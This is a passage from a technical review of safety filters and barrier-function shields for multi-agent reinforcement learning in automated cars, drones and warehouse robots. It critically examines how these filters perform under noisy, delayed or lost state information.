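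According to the researchers' slides, the method in *A Safety Guaranteed Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2025) guarantees safety during training and evaluation. Their theorem shows only that the cars stay safe if the barrier constraints hold at the start and the program continues to satisfy them. It does not show that the program always has a solution when steering and braking have limits, or when several neighbours impose constraints at once.

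This test was more realistic than the one by Xu and colleagues in one respect. The barriers use a simplified model of a car, while the simulator uses a physics engine, so the cars do not move exactly as the model predicts. This mismatch may have caused some of the failures.

### Conflicts, progress and deadlock

No study has tested all three methods on the same task, and their measures of safety differ. Their designs still suggest where each would have trouble.

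The backup-horizon filter is the only one of the three with a proof that a whole team's constraints never conflict. That proof needs a manoeuvre that brings every vehicle to a safe stop. An air taxi would need a different manoeuvre that it could safely continue indefinitely, such as circling in reserved airspace. The layered method needs no such manoeuvre, but its guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles. HMARL-CBF imposes all of a car's constraints together and has no proven fallback if they conflict.

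None of the proofs shows that agents will reach their goals. Standing still is always safe under the backup-horizon filter, so the filter allows a permanent deadlock. The vehicles in the model cannot reverse, so two cars that stopped across each other's routes could not back away. Xu and colleagues rely on the policy to avoid this problem, and its training reward includes a penalty for deadlock. Every vehicle in the replayed traffic reached its goal, which suggests that deadlock was rare on that roundabout.

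Aircraft that cannot stop may instead circle without reaching their destinations. Choi and colleagues saw a mild form of this in a flight with three real drones. The drones flew with the filter on but used a policy trained without it. The filter kept one drone away from the others, so it missed a waypoint and had to make a second pass. The group took 25.3 seconds, compared with 13.0 seconds for drones trained with the layered method.

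In HMARL-CBF, a car can slow down or change lanes to let others through, and the time limit stops it from endlessly pursuing a skill it cannot complete. But when Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 m, the success rate at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%. Some cars got stuck while changing lanes, and others hit the edge of the road.

### Exact states without delay

All three methods had accurate information about nearby agents. The MetaDrive simulator gave each car its neighbours' positions, and a motion-capture system measured every drone's position 100 times a second in Choi and colleagues' flights.

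The guarantee by Xu and colleagues depends most directly on exact, undelayed states, because two vehicles can divide a budget correctly only if they compute it from the same states. If a message arrives a tenth of a second late, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 1.4 m from its reported position, 14 times the required clearance between vehicles.

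## Tests of safety layers when the state is false

Very few studies have put a safety layer over several learning agents and then given that layer false states. Three have, two with automated cars and one with warehouse robots, and the two car studies share five authors. The errors in all three come from noise, fixed offsets, delays or lost messages. None uses an adversary that picks errors to cause collisions.

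### A robust policy above a robust controller

*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) presents Safe-RMM, the earliest of these systems, which is designed for automated cars that share the road with human drivers. Each automated car has exact data on its own state but may receive false positions and speeds for other vehicles. A learned policy selects a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a controller computes the steering and acceleration.

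The method trains the policy with MAPPO and adds a second critic. The usual critic helps to estimate an action's advantage A, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The second critic estimates Q, the worst return that could follow if errors in the state changed the policy's choices. Training favours actions with a high A + κQ, where κ is a weight. If driving on at an intersection has an advantage 2 points higher than waiting but a worst-case return 10 points lower, the car learns to wait when κ is above 0.2. The method needs no false states during training.

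The controller plans a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, carries out the first and plans again, a method known as model predictive control. Its barrier keeps other vehicles outside an ellipse around the car:

b = Δx²/(k₁v)² + Δy²/(k₂v)² − 1 ≥ 0

Δx and Δy are the distances to the other vehicle along the two axes, v is the car's own speed, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The ellipse grows with the car's speed and shrinks to a point when the car stops, so a stopped car meets the condition no matter how close another vehicle comes. Zhang and colleagues allow for false states by using the robust barrier condition, which must hold for every state within ε of the reported one.

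They tested the system in the driving simulator CARLA with three kinds of error:

- Random errors lie anywhere between −3 and 3.
- Errors that last over time shift the reported states of all vehicles by 3.5 to 5.5 in one direction for part of a run.
- Errors tied to certain vehicles shift the reported states of a few randomly chosen vehicles by the same amount for the whole run.

The errors affect both position and speed, presumably in metres and metres per second. In the intersection scenario, two human-driven cars run a red light at about 10 m/s as three automated cars cross. On the highway, three automated cars follow three human-driven ones, one of which brakes suddenly. (The simulator drives the "human" cars.)

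### Collisions in 50 episodes

The table shows the number of collisions in 50 episodes per setting.

| Scenario | Method | True states | Random errors | Certain vehicles | Lasting over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Learned policy, no safety layer | 33 | 41 | 36 | 30 |
| Intersection | Learned policy, ordinary barrier shield | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Intersection | Fixed rules, robust predictive controller | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
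| Intersection | Safe-RMM without the worst-case critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intersection | Safe-RMM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway | Learned policy, no safety layer | 35 | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| Highway | Learned policy, ordinary barrier shield | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Highway | Safe-RMM without the worst-case critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway | Safe-RMM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary shield comes from *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022). For each manoeuvre, the shield checks whether a quadratic program can find a control that keeps a safe following distance. The policy may choose only manoeuvres that pass, and if none pass, the car makes an emergency stop. The shield treats the reported states as correct.

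False states did not make the shielded cars collide more often. Over both scenarios, they had 3 collisions in 100 episodes with true states and 9 in 300 with false ones, a rate of 3% in both. The unprotected policy's collision rate also barely changed, from 68% with true states to 72% with false ones. One likely reason is that the offsets could go in either direction, and an error that makes another car look too close usually only makes a driver more cautious. The test is also small. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% would require about 750 episodes with each kind of state.

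With zero collisions in 50 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Safe-RMM had no collisions in 300 episodes across the six settings with false states, which lowers that limit to about 1%. The difference between its 0 collisions and the ordinary shield's 9 is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show that the robust barrier condition helped, because the shielded cars also used a simpler controller that does not plan ahead, a different barrier and a separately trained policy. A fairer test would have run Safe-RMM's own controller with the ordinary barrier condition.

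Safe-RMM also had no collisions without its worst-case critic, so the critic does not explain that result. At the intersection, the critic raised the return by 3 to 4%, but most of that gain also appeared with true states, and there was no consistent gain on the highway. The safety therefore seems to come from the controller. However, a robust predictive controller under fixed rules had 8 collisions in 200 episodes, two of them with true states. Safe-RMM's policy was trained together with its controller and was penalized whenever the controller could not find a solution, so it probably learned to avoid those situations. The penalty also implies that the controller sometimes finds no solution, in which case the barrier theorem no longer applies.

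### An error bound without a number

The theorem requires every error to stay within ε, but Zhang and colleagues give no value for ε. It would have to be at least 5.5 to cover the larger offsets. A traffic lane is about 3.5 m wide, so if the errors also apply sideways, a car reported in the next lane might be straight ahead. A controller that allowed for this could hardly overtake, yet Safe-RMM had the highest or nearly the highest return in every setting. The ε it used was therefore probably smaller than some of the errors.

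The printed optimisation problem also includes the ordinary barrier condition instead of the robust one. If the experiments used that version, the results are evidence for predictive control and a well-trained policy, but they do not test robust barriers.

Even with a correct bound, the controller can drop the constraint for a vehicle if a false position puts that vehicle in the wrong lane. The controller applies the barrier only to vehicles ahead in the same lane, in the lane the car is moving into, or merging from another road.

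### Late messages between cars

*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) presents RSR-MARL, a framework that includes message delays in training. It trains a team in the CARLA simulator, then runs the policies unchanged on physical one-tenth-scale cars.

The policy again has a worst-case critic. A barrier-based shield corrects the policy's actions using the neighbours' last reported states, with wider safety margins to allow for delay. If no safe action exists, the car makes an emergency stop. Smith and colleagues do not give the width of these margins or prove that they cover the error.

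Each row of the table shows results from 50 simulated highway episodes. The model cars choose an action every 0.1 s, so if the simulated cars do the same, a delay of two steps is 0.2 s. Smith and colleagues expect delays of 0.05 to 0.2 s in real road networks.

| System | Delay in steps | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, predictive controller | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| Full system, predictive controller | 2 | 2 | 125 |
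| Full system, predictive controller | 5 | 1 | 162 |
| Full system, predictive controller | Varies from 0 to 5 | 0 | 140 |
| Full system, simpler controller | 2 | 2 | 130 |
| Full system, simpler controller | Varies from 0 to 5 | 0 | 124 |
| Safe-RMM | 2 | 15 | 76 |
| No shield | 2 | 42 | 29 |
| No shield or robust training | 2 | 45 | 25 |

Safe-RMM had no collisions on the highway in its own tests, but it had 15 under a two-step delay. The position errors were probably smaller with the delay, since a car at 10 m/s moves only 2 m in 0.2 s. But delay errors tend to make a situation look safer than it is. An approaching car is closer than its last message indicates, and a car that has just braked still appears to be moving at its old speed. The two highway tests may also differ in other ways, but the earlier collision-free results do not extend to every kind of false state.

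Adding the shield again reduced collisions far more than robust training did, from 42 to 2. Robust training without a shield changed them from 45 to 42, which could easily be chance. The full system was also much safer than Safe-RMM, but it had both wider margins and training with delays, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Smith and colleagues describe the shield as a formal guarantee, but the full system had five collisions in 200 episodes with fixed delays, so at least one assumption of the guarantee must have failed. They also recommend training with varying delays, but the difference between 0 and 2 collisions is too small to support this. The highest return came with the longest delay, which suggests that the training runs varied a lot by chance.

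### Tests on model cars

The model cars estimated their own states with laser scanners, cameras and motion sensors, and exchanged messages over Wi-Fi. Smith and colleagues measured a delay of 10 to 20 ms per message. But the cars sent only five messages a second, so the latest message could be about 0.22 s old just before the next one arrived. At 1 m/s, the target speed in the training reward, a car moves 22 cm in that time.

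The tests used a three-lane track and a two-lane oval, each with zero, one and two obstacles. The full system had no collisions. With zero, one and two obstacles, Safe-RMM had 0, 1 and 2 collisions, the system without a shield had 1, 2 and 3, and the system without communication had 0, 1 and 1. The results table doesn't give the number of runs, so collision rates can't be calculated. Every method also had identical counts on the two tracks, which would be very unlikely if the trials were independent. The tests show that the system can run on real cars with real sensor errors, but they are weak evidence about how safe it is.

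The shield changed the command in about 14% of steps on the real cars. Most of these corrections came when a car approached fast using delayed information, when the car ahead had braked but its message had not yet arrived, or when a car estimated its lane wrongly. Even with late messages, communication reduced the share of corrected steps from 18.7% to 11.4%.

### Lost messages in a warehouse

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) divides a team of robots on a grid into four groups. Each group's coordinator knows where its own robots are but relies on messages to locate the others. When a message goes missing, a neural network predicts its contents from earlier messages.

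A learned policy proposes actions for a group of robots, and a filter checks them one step ahead. The filter lists every cell that another group's robots could reach in the next step, and rejects any plan that would put a robot in one of those cells. It then tries up to 500 alternatives that change the actions of at most two robots. If none passes, the group waits. Waiting is safe as long as the other groups know which cells are occupied, because their filters then keep their robots out of those cells.

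The proof covers a single step and requires the correct current positions of the other groups' robots. If the network's prediction is off by one cell, an occupied cell can look free.

With 20% of messages lost, Sun and colleagues saw no collisions in 100 episodes for each team size from 40 to 100 robots. For any one team size, this result is compatible with collisions in up to about 3% of episodes. The filter changed between 3.5% and 7.9% of the robots' actions.

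Long gaps in communication are rare when 20% of messages are lost. If losses are independent, the chance that three given messages in a row are all lost is 0.8%, compared with 22% at 60% loss. Sun and colleagues also tested losses of 40% and 60%, but for those they report only how many robots reached their goals, not collisions. They also give no collision rate without the filter, so it is unclear how often a lost message put the robots in danger.

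### Which layer needs the current state

In these three studies, the policy and the safety layer receive the same late or false information, so the results cannot show which layer depends more on correct data. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, gave the two layers different information in a simulation of up to 100 drones. The drones, which do not learn, follow a route planned in advance, steer away from crowds, and use a barrier filter to avoid collisions.

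The drones take turns broadcasting on one radio channel, and the others measure the sender's position during its turn. If each turn lasts 5 ms, a swarm of 100 gets an update on each drone only every 0.5 s. The filter tries to keep drones 0.7 m apart, and they collide at 0.3 m, so an estimate must be wrong by 0.4 m to cause a collision. Two drones with a closing speed of 4 m/s cover that distance in 0.1 s.

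When the drones had to pass through a single gate, none collided in 250 runs with update intervals of up to 125 ms. At 250 ms, 7% of the drones collided in a swarm of 25, 48% in a swarm of 50 and 95% in a swarm of 100. Measurement noise without delay caused no collisions, but it made delay more dangerous if each error lasted until the next broadcast. With 100 drones and an interval of 125 ms, 48% collided when errors lasted that long and none when the noise changed every 10 ms, because a lasting error keeps pushing the filter in the same direction, while rapidly changing errors largely cancel out.

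Widening the safety margin increased collisions. With 50 drones and an interval of 250 ms, increasing the required distance from 0.7 m to between 0.9 and 1.3 m raised the share of drones that collided from 48% to between 63% and 72%. The gate was only 2.3 m wide, so the drones could not keep the extra distance, and the filter relaxed its constraints more often. The wider margins in Smith and colleagues' shield might therefore fail in dense traffic, although they may work well on an open road.

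Predicting where the neighbours are now worked much better. Fitting a straight line through each neighbour's last four reported positions reduced the 48% to 3%, and a small neural network reduced it to zero. The next table shows the share of drones that collided in a test with two gates when only one layer received the network's predictions.

| Route steering uses | Filter uses | 50 drones, 250 ms | 100 drones, 500 ms |
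|---|---|---|---|
| Old positions | Old positions | 35% | 100% |
| Predicted positions | Old positions | 35% | 100% |
| Old positions | Predicted positions | 0.4% | 11% |
| Predicted positions | Predicted positions | 0.4% | 8% |

Almost all the benefit came from giving the predictions to the filter. The filter requires each neighbour's position, while the route steering uses only the crowd's average density, which changes little in half a second. A learned policy that reacts to individual neighbours might depend more on fresh data than this steering does.

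Prediction can also cause collisions. Extrapolating a straight line through only the last two positions magnified the measurement noise and raised collisions from 48% to 84%. Even the neural network caused a few collisions at short intervals, where the old positions were good enough, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues advise switching prediction on only when the delay exceeds the safe limit. Their drones can change velocity instantly and fly on after a collision, so the figures are more reliable for where collisions begin than for how many drones a real swarm would lose.

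Prediction also helps when the barrier is a neural network. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, trained a barrier and controller for ten robots whose communication delays grew with the number of neighbours in radio range. For car-like robots, they first trained the controller without delays, then added a separately trained predictor. Fewer runs ended in a collision, and the improvement must come from the predictor, because the controller had not changed. They also tried applying the controller's corrections only when the learned barrier indicated danger. Robots then reached their goals more reliably but collided more often.

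Capelli, Fouad and colleagues (2021) tested a barrier controller on physical robots in *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions* and found that communication delays significantly affected it. The controller keeps a team within radio contact and involves no learning.

### Errors chosen by an attacker

An attacker can choose the moment and direction of an error, so an attack would be a harder test than any of these. Zhu and colleagues studied attacks on teams that were trained to respect safety limits but had no filter, and they describe the study as the first of its kind. They also prove an upper bound on the safety cost an attack can add, which grows with the square of the number of attacked agents but only in proportion to the perturbation budget. Real attacks may add much less than the bound allows, but it is a reason to vary the number of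 attacked agents in a test as well as the size of the errors.

Work on safety layers that withstand the worst case has concentrated on single systems. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a safety filter that accounts for uncertainty in the state when a system's perception model is under attack. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) computes a shield's allowed actions from a game that includes the worst possible delay, and tests the shield on CARLA's built-in driver. For teams, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists as an open problem the design of barrier functions that work with partial observations and intermittent communication.
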